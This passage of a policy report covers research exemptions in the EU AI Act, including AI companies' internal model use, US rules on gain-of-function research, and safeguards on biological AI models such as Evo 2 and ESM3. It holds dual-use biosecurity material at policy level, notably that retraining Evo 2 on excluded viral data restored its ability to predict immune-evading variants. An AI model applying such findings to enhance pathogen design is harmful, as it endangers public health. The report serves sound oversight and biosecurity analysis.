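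Both camps also complain that the Act doesn't define scientific research. Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, does define it for its own purposes, but Wyber is right that no general definition exists. The Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR in November 2025, and Wyber expects it could become a reference point for other EU laws.

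Official guidance on the exemptions has been slow. In its plans for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission promised to work "with priority" on guidance, including on how the exemptions apply to the development of medicines and medical devices. In a 30 July update, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists Commission guidelines on high-risk systems, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on research. Wernick and Meding also note there is no case law yet.

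### Can an AI company call internal use research?

AI companies often use a new model themselves before releasing it, or instead of releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public launch. Employees can use such a model to write code, review security or help train the next model. If the model's purpose is AI research, the company might argue that the Act's research exemption covers it.

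Pistillo (2025) examines this argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He finds good reasons to think that the Act generally covers internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union", and the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers. The Act could also cover a company based outside the EU if its European staff use the system or its output.

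The Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply when a company places a model on the market, and its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company could therefore argue that the rules don't cover a model it has never released.

Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Models need software tools and permissions to do useful work, so most models in internal use are probably parts of systems. He adds that under the companies' reading, the Act would, strangely, cover a company's simpler internal tools but not its most capable models.

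But Recital 97 also lifts the duties on a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could more easily claim this exemption for a model that summarises its meetings than for one that writes the training code for its next product.

If the Act does cover internal use, a company could still claim the scientific-use exemption. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. He argues that a model with several uses fails the "sole purpose" test, and notes that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He borrows definitions of both from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research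 aims to develop a product or the substance itself, for instance by scaling up production.

By analogy, the exemption would cover models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw so they can study it in a controlled setting, and models built for research into how neural networks work internally. It would not cover a system for fixing weaknesses in the company's products or making its chips run more efficiently.

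Pistillo acknowledges several problems with this analogy. Scientific research can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, so size is a doubtful test. The GDPR's recitals also give research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A project's purpose can be hard to determine. An AI system might discover a new learning method in a company's purely scientific project, and the company might then use the method in its next commercial model. The wording of Article 2(6) may also create a loophole, since it refers to "AI systems *or* AI models". A company could build a special research system around a general-purpose model and claim that the system is exempt.

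Pistillo's reading is convincing for any model that a company also sells or plans to sell, because research is then not the model's only purpose. A company has a stronger case for the exemption if it trains a model solely for its own scientists and never releases it. Outsiders would also have the least opportunity to test such a model. The dispute matters less for models that a company intends to release, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already commits its signatories to assess serious risks throughout development.

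California's Senate Bill 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. The EU may soon have to settle the question through enforcement. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported on the first such test, and the status of internal use could matter in cases about incidents inside an AI company.

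### Research exclusions in two other laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like the AI Act's development-phase exemption, this exclusion depends on a system's stage, but its limit is based on possible harm rather than on whether a test takes place outside a laboratory. The treaty would cover the hospital's silent test if the test could interfere with the patients' rights, such as their privacy. The treaty excludes national defence without this condition. It binds governments, not developers, and takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

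New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, instead exempts a type of institution. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, accredited colleges and universities do not count as large developers to the extent that they are doing academic research. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Under the June text, a company's laboratory could not use the exclusion, even for scientific work. The exclusion would have had little effect at first, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which is beyond most university budgets. If a university built such a model and sold all the rights to it, the buyer would take on the duties of a large developer.

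## US oversight of dangerous biology research, from vaccine exclusions to AI design

The United States adopted a purpose-based exemption for dangerous biology research in 2017 and has rewritten its rules twice since. The rules concern *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists alter an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Much of this work is harmless, but some makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Officials wrote the rules for laboratories, but the rules now also determine how much federal review a scientist faces for designing a virus with AI.

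### The vaccine exclusion of 2017

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) set out how agencies could resume them. This guidance is known as the P3CO framework, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It covered "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogens (enhanced PPPs), meaning pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent and that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill.

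The framework called for a special review before an agency funded a project that would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks, that the institution could respond to an accident, and that no equally effective method carried less risk. The framework did not bind agencies, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which leads federal research on threats to public health, set up its own review along these lines.

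Surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing viruses, was exempt, as was developing and producing vaccines. The vaccine exemption included the "generation of high growth strains", which are versions of a virus that multiply fast enough to make vaccine in bulk. If exempt work changed a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, "the resulting pathogens are not considered to be enhanced PPPs".

The exclusion therefore applied even when the work increased the hazard. Suppose two laboratories make the same change to the same flu virus, allowing it to spread more easily. If one laboratory is studying how pandemics begin and the other is developing a vaccine, only the first project would need the special review.

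The framework gave no reason for the exclusion and referred readers to a 2016 report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee. The later *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) justified a similar list on the grounds that such work typically does not produce an enhanced pathogen. That is a good reason to expect few vaccine projects to need review, but it does not explain why a vaccine project that did produce an enhanced pathogen should be exempt.

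Some vaccine research involves risky changes to pathogens. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes "self-disseminating" vaccines, which spread through wild animals without each one being injected. In a 2016 study, researchers worked on such a vaccine against Ebola in African wildlife. GAO classed the experiments as gain-of-function research of concern because they increased the infectivity of a pathogen known to infect people, though they did not make Ebola more likely to pass from animals to humans. The P3CO framework might not have covered them anyway, since it applied only to research involving pathogens with pandemic potential.

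Exempt projects still faced other checks. Institutions with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main research agency within HHS, needed a biosafety committee to review work with engineered genetic material. Laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens had to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Separate policies on dual-use research covered certain experiments with 15 agents and toxins. These checks provided substantial substitute review, but none required the department-level panel to weigh the risk of starting a pandemic.

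According to GAO, NIH referred only four projects of any kind to that panel between 2018 and July 2025. HHS accepted three after researchers changed them or removed parts, and did not fund the fourth. By comparison, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the dual-use list, although most would not have qualified for the panel.

In a letter in *Compiled Written Public Comments to the National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity* (2023), the bioethicist Nir Eyal and colleagues asked why only three of at least 11 apparently qualifying studies had reached the panel by late 2022. Their figures came from a news article in *Science*. Some of the gap may reflect caution, because an NIH committee could let researchers drop the risky part of a proposal instead of sending the proposal to the panel. The figures do not measure how many projects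 did not go to the panel because of the vaccine and surveillance exclusions, since agencies had no enhanced pathogen to report when the framework did not count it as one.

### The advisory board's proposal

In January 2023, NSABB (2023) presented a draft recommendation to remove the "blanket exclusions" for surveillance and vaccine work and to have departments urgently review research critical for public health or national security.

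The combination addresses the best practical argument for the exclusions, which is that review could delay the response to an outbreak. A fast review can meet that concern without treating all vaccine work as safe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, the board also wanted to widen the range of pathogens under review and found that the framework gave researchers and their institutions too small a role in identifying risky projects.

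Eyal and colleagues went further and called for legally binding rules without exceptions. They argued that even if 90% of qualifying research went through review, a single accident in the other 10% could do too much harm. They also proposed tiers of review, so that only the riskiest studies would face the most demanding process. The rules could then cover routine vaccine strains without subjecting them to the same review as experiments to make bird flu airborne.

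Microbiologists had mixed reactions. Their professional body, the American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2023), said it supported the board's work, but in comments to the White House it warned that overly rigid standards would slow scientists' response to new threats and the development of countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. It wanted reviewers to be able to adjust the balance of risk and benefit when a threat was imminent. ASM was objecting to slow or inflexible review more than arguing for no review, so a fast procedure for urgent cases could address much of its concern.

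Whether review would delay vaccines also depends on whether the research contributes to them. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four said that gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. One who said it had helped noted that scientists had used it to generate the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture to test a vaccine. One who disagreed said that developers respond to threats found in nature, not to ones created in a laboratory.

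Researchers from Japan and the UK sided with the opponents in the NSABB collection. They argued that pathogens mutate too fast for anyone to pick vaccine strains far in advance, and that methods such as mRNA had mattered more during COVID-19. But this dispute is about experiments that deliberately make pathogens more dangerous. Reviewing those experiments might delay few vaccines, while reviewing every high-growth strain could delay routine vaccine production.

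### The 2024 compromise

The government's May 2024 policy replaced the P3CO framework and the older dual-use policies. It sorted research into two categories. Category 1 research involved listed pathogens and toxins, and required review by the institution and the funding agency. Category 2 research involved pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and also required review by a federal department.

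Section 6.1 listed three kinds of research that were "not typically within scope" of Category 2: surveillance, vaccine work, and developing antiviral treatments for viruses already circulating in people. The list added one item to the 2017 exclusion and changed its legal effect. The 2017 wording did not count a pathogen as enhanced if it came from vaccine work. Under the 2024 wording, vaccine researchers could usually expect no Category 2 review, but they had to watch for unexpected results and seek review if their work might produce an enhanced pathogen.

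The list could still have reduced scrutiny in practice, because a researcher who saw "vaccines" on it might have stopped checking. The surveillance entry applied only if nobody had modified the pathogen to make it more transmissible or virulent in people, while the vaccine entry had no such condition. But the list concerned only Category 2, so a vaccine project on a listed pathogen could still need Category 1 review.

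For emergencies, the government chose a waiver instead of the urgent review that the advisory board had proposed. A department's secretary could suspend the policy's oversight for all research proposals on a chosen pathogen for 180 days, and renew the suspension. The secretary had to decide that the research was urgent, that the suspension was necessary for an effective response, and that the benefits exceeded the risks. Other laws and the institution's duty to work safely still applied.

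This waiver was broader than the one in the EU's AI Act, under which an authority decides on each system separately and the full assessment continues. A US secretary could have exempted every project on a new flu virus, including those that contributed nothing to the emergency response.

The policy also included voluntary guidance on computational biology. Section 6.2.2 encouraged institutions to oversee *in silico* research (done entirely by computer) if it could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel biological agent or toxin. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks and, where appropriate, plan how to share results and datasets responsibly.

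### The 2026 funding ban

In May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It ordered a replacement policy and a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026. The White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a report for a federation of biology societies.

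The policy classifies research by its likely consequences, not by a list of pathogens. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and cannot receive federal money, if it meets two conditions. First, it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, or recreating an extinct one. Second, it could have significant negative consequences for society. Research can meet the first condition even if the researchers do not intend any of the seven outcomes. Vaccine projects that meet both conditions are not exempt.

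If a project could produce one of these outcomes, the researchers must assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent those outcomes. A single review body for all federal agencies then examines the proposal, normally within 90 days, before the funding agency decides. The policy calls this an "independent third-party" body, but federal agencies will set it up and its members will include officials. All members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The body must also publish yearly reports on its recommendations, which should give outsiders more information than they had about the P3CO panel.

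Researchers still make the first judgment about their own work. They must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and an institutional official certifies the application. Funding agencies check these statements, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of those that say the policy does not apply each year. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

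Health and security purposes can now speed up review but not remove it. An agency head may request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days, if the research is needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. This is close to what the advisory board recommended in 2023. One weakness is that reviewers could feel pressure to agree with the agency head, who must already believe that the benefits exceed the risks when making the request.

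Purpose can also influence how reviewers apply the ban. A footnote in the policy calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harms, and the introduction says the policy does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products". An official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the banned research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". If reviewers follow that description, they might allow a sufficiently valuable vaccine project even though it meets the definition of dangerous research. A stricter reading would ban the project regardless of its expected benefits.

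This uncertainty worries people on both sides of the debate. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports the views of two American experts. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

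The projects already on hold support the concern about excessive caution. The executive order led agencies to pause 40 projects in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, and about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. Agencies also stopped some antibody research, so a medical purpose did not spare these projects extra scrutiny. But the pause shows only how agencies applied the order, and the new review body might clear many of them.

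The researchers may have to wait some time for an answer, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps the projects on hold until both the review body and agency guidance are in place. The body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy sets the deadline for agency guidance at 17 November 2026 in one section and 16 January 2027 in another. It is unclear whether agencies met the October and November dates.

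### Why computer designs remain outside the ban

The 2026 policy treats computational work differently from laboratory work. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy", even if it produces designs for new biological agents. The only exception is work with an *entity of concern*, a term that covers research in certain foreign countries and research outside the United States by certain foreign institutions or individuals. The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer.

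Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to help vaccine makers prepare, so it uses an AI model to design versions of a virus's surface protein that existing antibodies might miss. If the team only publishes the designs, the ban does not apply. If its proposal includes building a virus with one of the new proteins, the project needs review and may be ineligible for funding. If a partner in a country of concern helps with the computer work, the government cannot fund the project. These outcomes depend on the team's methods and partners, so they would be the same if the team only wanted to test the AI model.

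Research that is "not prohibited" is still subject to some checks, because researchers must evaluate all their life-science projects against the policy's definitions and consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones. But the definitions of both banned and reviewable research require work "with a biological agent", so a project that exists only on a computer would normally fall outside both.

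The new policy also drops the 2024 advice that institutions review risky computational models, a small loss because the advice was voluntary. In its place, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as an oversight body, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop a project.

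NIH's draft policy on general biosafety has a similar limit. According to NIH's summary (2026), it would extend the existing rules on engineered genetic material to naturally occurring pathogens and toxins. It would apply to research "in laboratory settings" with physical hazards such as microbes, modified cells and toxins. The public comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

Safety is a good reason to separate computer work from laboratory work. A file cannot infect a technician or escape through a ventilation system, so most biosafety measures, such as sealed rooms and protective clothing, would not make it safer. Computer work can also replace dangerous experiments. The Japanese and British researchers who wrote to the advisory board expected computer simulations and genetic analysis to explain how viruses jump between species, without anyone having to create an enhanced virus. If a simulation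 needed as much review as the experiment it replaced, researchers would have less reason to choose the safer method.

Scientists often have to make and test a designed molecule to learn whether it works. The policy covers that step if the government is paying for it and the result could be dangerous. Reviewing projects at that point lets officials focus on a few plans instead of examining every protein a computer proposes.

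Research can also cause harm without an accident, by producing knowledge that could help someone do damage. The 2026 policy expressly includes these *information hazards* among the negative consequences for society that reviewers should consider. GAO describes a laboratory example from 2001, when scientists created a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccines and existing immunity. The publication raised fears that terrorists could use the same techniques on smallpox. A computational project can also produce dangerous knowledge, without involving the physical agent that would trigger a review.

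AI makes this more important. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a group of engineering-biology researchers, notes that tools such as RFdiffusion can design molecules not found in nature for use in medicines or materials. As these tools get better at predicting what will work, people will learn more from a design before testing it in a laboratory. The Trump administration warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens, as Nextgov reports.

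The requirement to review a plan before making the agent is weakest against the people most likely to misuse a design. It applies to researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding, while other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. Someone who downloads a published design and orders the DNA from a commercial supplier has no grant proposal to submit. Other controls may still stop that person, such as the supplier's screening of orders, the law on select agents or safeguards in the AI model.

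When only a few expert laboratories could turn a genetic sequence into a working organism, controlling laboratory work controlled most of the danger. Cheaper DNA synthesis makes this approach less effective because more people can attempt the later steps, although assembling and growing a dangerous virus still takes skill and equipment. Whether work happens on a computer or in a laboratory therefore remains a useful guide to the risk of accidents, but a less reliable guide to the risk of deliberate misuse.

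Officials could address that risk without reviewing all computational biology. The 2024 advice singled out models that directly enable the design of dangerous agents, and a future policy could make that advice a requirement for federally funded projects. Reviewers would then need a way to decide which models qualify and how much of the work scientists can safely share. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* describes an Academies workshop where participants discussed that problem, including which criteria to use and how to preserve the openness of science.

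## Safeguards on biological AI models compared with general AI models

The US policy of July 2026 leaves most computational biology outside its funding ban, so developers of biological AI models largely decide for themselves how much safety testing to do. A *biological AI model* learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological material. Developers usually present these models as tools for medicine and basic science. General-purpose chatbots can also help with dangerous biology, and their developers routinely test them for this risk. Comparing the two groups shows how scrutiny differs across hundreds of models, although the groups differ in much more than purpose.

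### What biological AI models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and function. EvolutionaryScale's model ESM3 learned to fill in missing information about proteins. A user can supply part of a sequence or keywords for a function, and the model proposes a protein that fits (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, 2026). Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, works with DNA. It learned from about nine trillion DNA letters and can estimate the effect of a mutation or write long new sequences.

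Some biological AI models are dual-use. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers need that information, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked in the laboratory. No published study has shown a working new human pathogen designed by AI. Many biological models have little to do with pathogens. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, focuses on tools that contribute to design and engineering and largely sets aside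 those for benign classification or quality control.

### Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models

In a 2026 survey for the funder Sentinel Bio, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, collected 1,196 models released since September 2024. It searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. An AI model discarded irrelevant papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. A second AI model recorded each system's training data, availability and safeguards from the remaining papers. The team left out 165 papers that had to be bought individually.

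People checked every field for 72 "notable" models, such as highly cited ones or those from prominent groups. For the other models, they checked the entries in which the AI had found a safeguard, but not those in which it had found none. The survey should therefore contain few false reports of safeguards, but it may omit some real ones.

A *risk assessment* counted only if it was a formal process before release, such as an analysis of possible misuse or a consultation with biosecurity experts. A *risk-related evaluation* had to test whether the model could do something dangerous. A *safeguard* had to be a concrete measure, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data, blocking outputs or restricting access. A statement that the benefits outweighed the risks did not count.

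Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, 2.3% had a risk-related evaluation and 3.2% had any safeguard. Most of those were frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the survey included because they can assist with biology. The approximate counts below are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

| | Frontier language models | All other models |
|---|---|---|
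| Models in the survey | 22 | 1,174 |
| With a risk assessment | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| With a risk-related evaluation | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| With a safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |

Missed safeguards could not explain a gap this large. Even if the AI had overlooked half of the safeguards on the other models, only 2.9% of those models would have them. An earlier count, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological tools.

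### Is purpose the reason?

Most of the specialised models are small and narrow. They typically have tens of millions to a few billion parameters, and about half of them design proteins or small molecules. A developer might reasonably skip a misuse test for a program that improves an industrial enzyme. But size is a poor guide to hazard in this field. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does, perhaps especially for misuse.

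Universities built most of the specialised models, while large companies with safety teams built the frontier ones. The 72 notable models allow a rough check on whether this difference matters. About 25 of them had safeguards. If the 72 include all 22 frontier language models, 95% of which had safeguards, then about 4 of the other 50 did, or 8%. That is more than five times the rate for specialised models as a whole, but far below the rate for frontier models. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which has an explicitly scientific purpose, was one of the few systems outside the frontier group with a documented assessment. A single example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that who makes a model matters more than its stated purpose.

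Academic researchers' habit of publishing their code or weights also limits which safeguards are practical, because users can then delete any filter. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can screen each question and answer. Among models with safeguards, 95% of frontier models had such filters, compared with only 6% of specialised models.

European law also treats biological and general AI models differently, but not because biological models serve good causes. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language. The EU AI Act's duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including biological ones, apply only to general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 seems to fall outside these duties because it generates proteins, not human language. The same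 reasoning would apply to a protein model whether it was built for making detergent or designing vaccines.

Qureshi and colleagues also say that even the smallest ESM3 exceeds the computing threshold, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ calculations, but that figure seems to be for the largest version. A common rule of thumb, six calculations per parameter for each unit of training data, gives only about 6 × 10²¹ for the smallest. The smallest version, which anyone can download, may therefore meet neither criterion.

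Developers may have assessed a model's risks even if their paper doesn't include a risk assessment. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) points out that research institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. This vetting could substitute for a review of the model, but it doesn't test what strangers could do with the model. Developers may also consider the risks informally. In *Protein Set Transformer*, a team that built a model of viral proteins judged the model's biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That reason is relevant, but the team was assessing its own model.

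Purpose more directly affects who can get a copy of some models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through its own service. According to Carter and Butchello, users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also download the weights. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the service refuses predictions for certain viral proteins. Google DeepMind cannot enforce that restriction on someone running a separate copy, so academic users get access that is harder to monitor. The company may simply be protecting its commercial interests, since academics are less likely to compete with it.

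General AI models, by contrast, are tested more closely on biology than on most other subjects. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had a week's access to versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before release and with the biological content filter switched off. It found that they performed above expert level on its tests of biological knowledge. Filters on general models can also obstruct legitimate research, and interviews in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, suggest that this happens often. A chatbot might refuse to help a scientist studying a virus, who could then download a specialised model with no filter.

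Epoch AI's survey found a large difference in documented safeguards between biological and general AI models, but it does not show that a beneficial purpose caused the difference. It also counts models that could help design a virus the same as those that could only help design a better detergent.

### How dangerous are the open models?

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, rated the hazard of AI-enabled biological tools directly in their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. They identified 1,131 tools, narrowed these to 367 with potentially advanced capabilities, and chose 57 for detailed assessment (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each of the 57 on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

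RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needing individual follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The researchers deliberately selected tools at the frontier, so these shares do not describe biological AI in general.

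Eight of the 13 Red tools, or 61.5%, were fully open source. This share is hard to interpret because availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. More informatively, Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and its accessibility. If developers had restricted their most hazardous tools, the more capable ones should have been harder to get. But with only 57 tools, all of them advanced, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

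RAND's summaries do not give the number of Red tools with safeguards. The *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that the index does not name the tools it assessed, so outsiders cannot easily work out the number. Epoch AI likewise does not publish its data on individual models' safeguards, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. Withholding these details keeps a list of dangerous, unprotected tools from people who would misuse them, but it also makes developers' choices harder to check.

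The index weakens the argument that specialised models lack safeguards because they are all harmless, but it doesn't establish how much harm the Red tools could do in practice. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded from the available studies that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. Developers who released open tools that year could therefore cite published research to support their view that the danger was low. That defence is weaker for tools released now, because by September 2026 Chan and colleagues had found clear evidence that AI helps with digital tasks, although laboratory skill remained a substantial barrier.

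### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 took precautions. The Arc Institute removed viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data. It also documented a risk assessment or evaluation before release. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and certain dangerous pathogens and toxins from the training data for the open, 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3. It kept the two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, on its own servers behind a safety filter.

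Removing the data had the intended effect. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans. The removal also made the tools worse for scientists studying those viruses for good reasons.

But anyone with a model's weights can train it further. In a later study, researchers gave Evo 2 some of the kinds of viral data its developers had excluded. The model became better at predicting human viruses, including which variants of the COVID-19 virus could evade immunity. Chan and colleagues call the recovered ability modest, and making a variant requires much more than predicting one. Still, the result shows that removing data from an open model mainly makes misuse harder, because someone must now find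 suitable data and have the computing power and skill to retrain the model, rather than just download it.

Closed weights would have protected Evo 2's safeguard better, but would have made the model harder for other scientists to examine and adapt. EvolutionaryScale's arrangement is a compromise, since the public can study the small model while the company keeps control of the stronger ones.

### Proposals based on hazard

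One way to make scrutiny depend less on purpose is to require tests of all the most capable biological models before release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes doing this during an "embargo window", while the developer can still change or withhold the model. It argues that evaluators should consider what a model could do after training on more data. For example, a test of Evo 2 exactly as released would have missed the ability that researchers later restored. Zakaria recommends deeper tests of the highest-priority tools and warns that risks change when users connect a biological tool to a general AI that can plan and repeat experiments. Testing each system separately could miss what they can do together.

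Other proposals would control biological data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools. Bloomfield and colleagues had already proposed five *biosecurity data levels*, with stricter controls for data that could give a model more dangerous capabilities.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control |
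|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access and activity logs |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
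| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would normally bring their code to the data in a secure computing environment, and staff would check the results before they left that environment. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would classify their own projects before collecting data, but a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal. A beneficial purpose would be a reason to grant access to sensitive data, but the checks would still apply.

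The plan covers only newly created data, so people could still retrain open models on the viral genomes already in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels rest on an untested assumption that models need detailed experimental data to learn the most dangerous skills. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread. If that approach keeps improving, level 1 data could prove as important as level 3 data.

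One proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives. This exception resembles the emergency waiver in the 2024 US research policy and has a similar weakness. Data released during an outbreak cannot be recalled, and would-be attackers may want the same data as vaccine developers.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, though this was not an endorsement of the five levels of data control. Yassif, a biosecurity expert at NTI, considers it an open question whether controls could be limited to data on human pathogens or would have to cover much more.

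NTI's own framework, by Carter and Butchello, would control access to the models according to four risk levels. Only models at the lowest level would be open for anyone to download. At level 2, users would need to confirm an email address and an institutional affiliation. Level 3 adds a stronger identity check and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, users would also have to document a specific project that needs the model. The requirements drop by one level if the developer runs the model on its own servers and monitors its use, so anyone could use a level 2 model under those conditions.

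A beneficial purpose does not lower a model's risk level in this framework. For example, Carter and Butchello assign level 3 to a model that redesigns a harmless gene therapy virus so that patients' immune systems will not block it, because the model designs ways around immunity. Their example for level 2 is a broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory. Models like Evo 2 and ESM3 would probably be at level 2 or higher, so even their open versions would need a basic identity check.

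The framework would burden legitimate researchers. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that tests of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. Small laboratories may also lack the staff to keep checking applicants for years after they publish a model. A shared platform could do this work for them, and Yassif says NTI plans to help build one as a demonstration and to help define the risk levels more clearly. The framework is voluntary, and without a full expert assessment, developers would choose the risk level for their own models.

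## Health: when a medical purpose brings more review and when less

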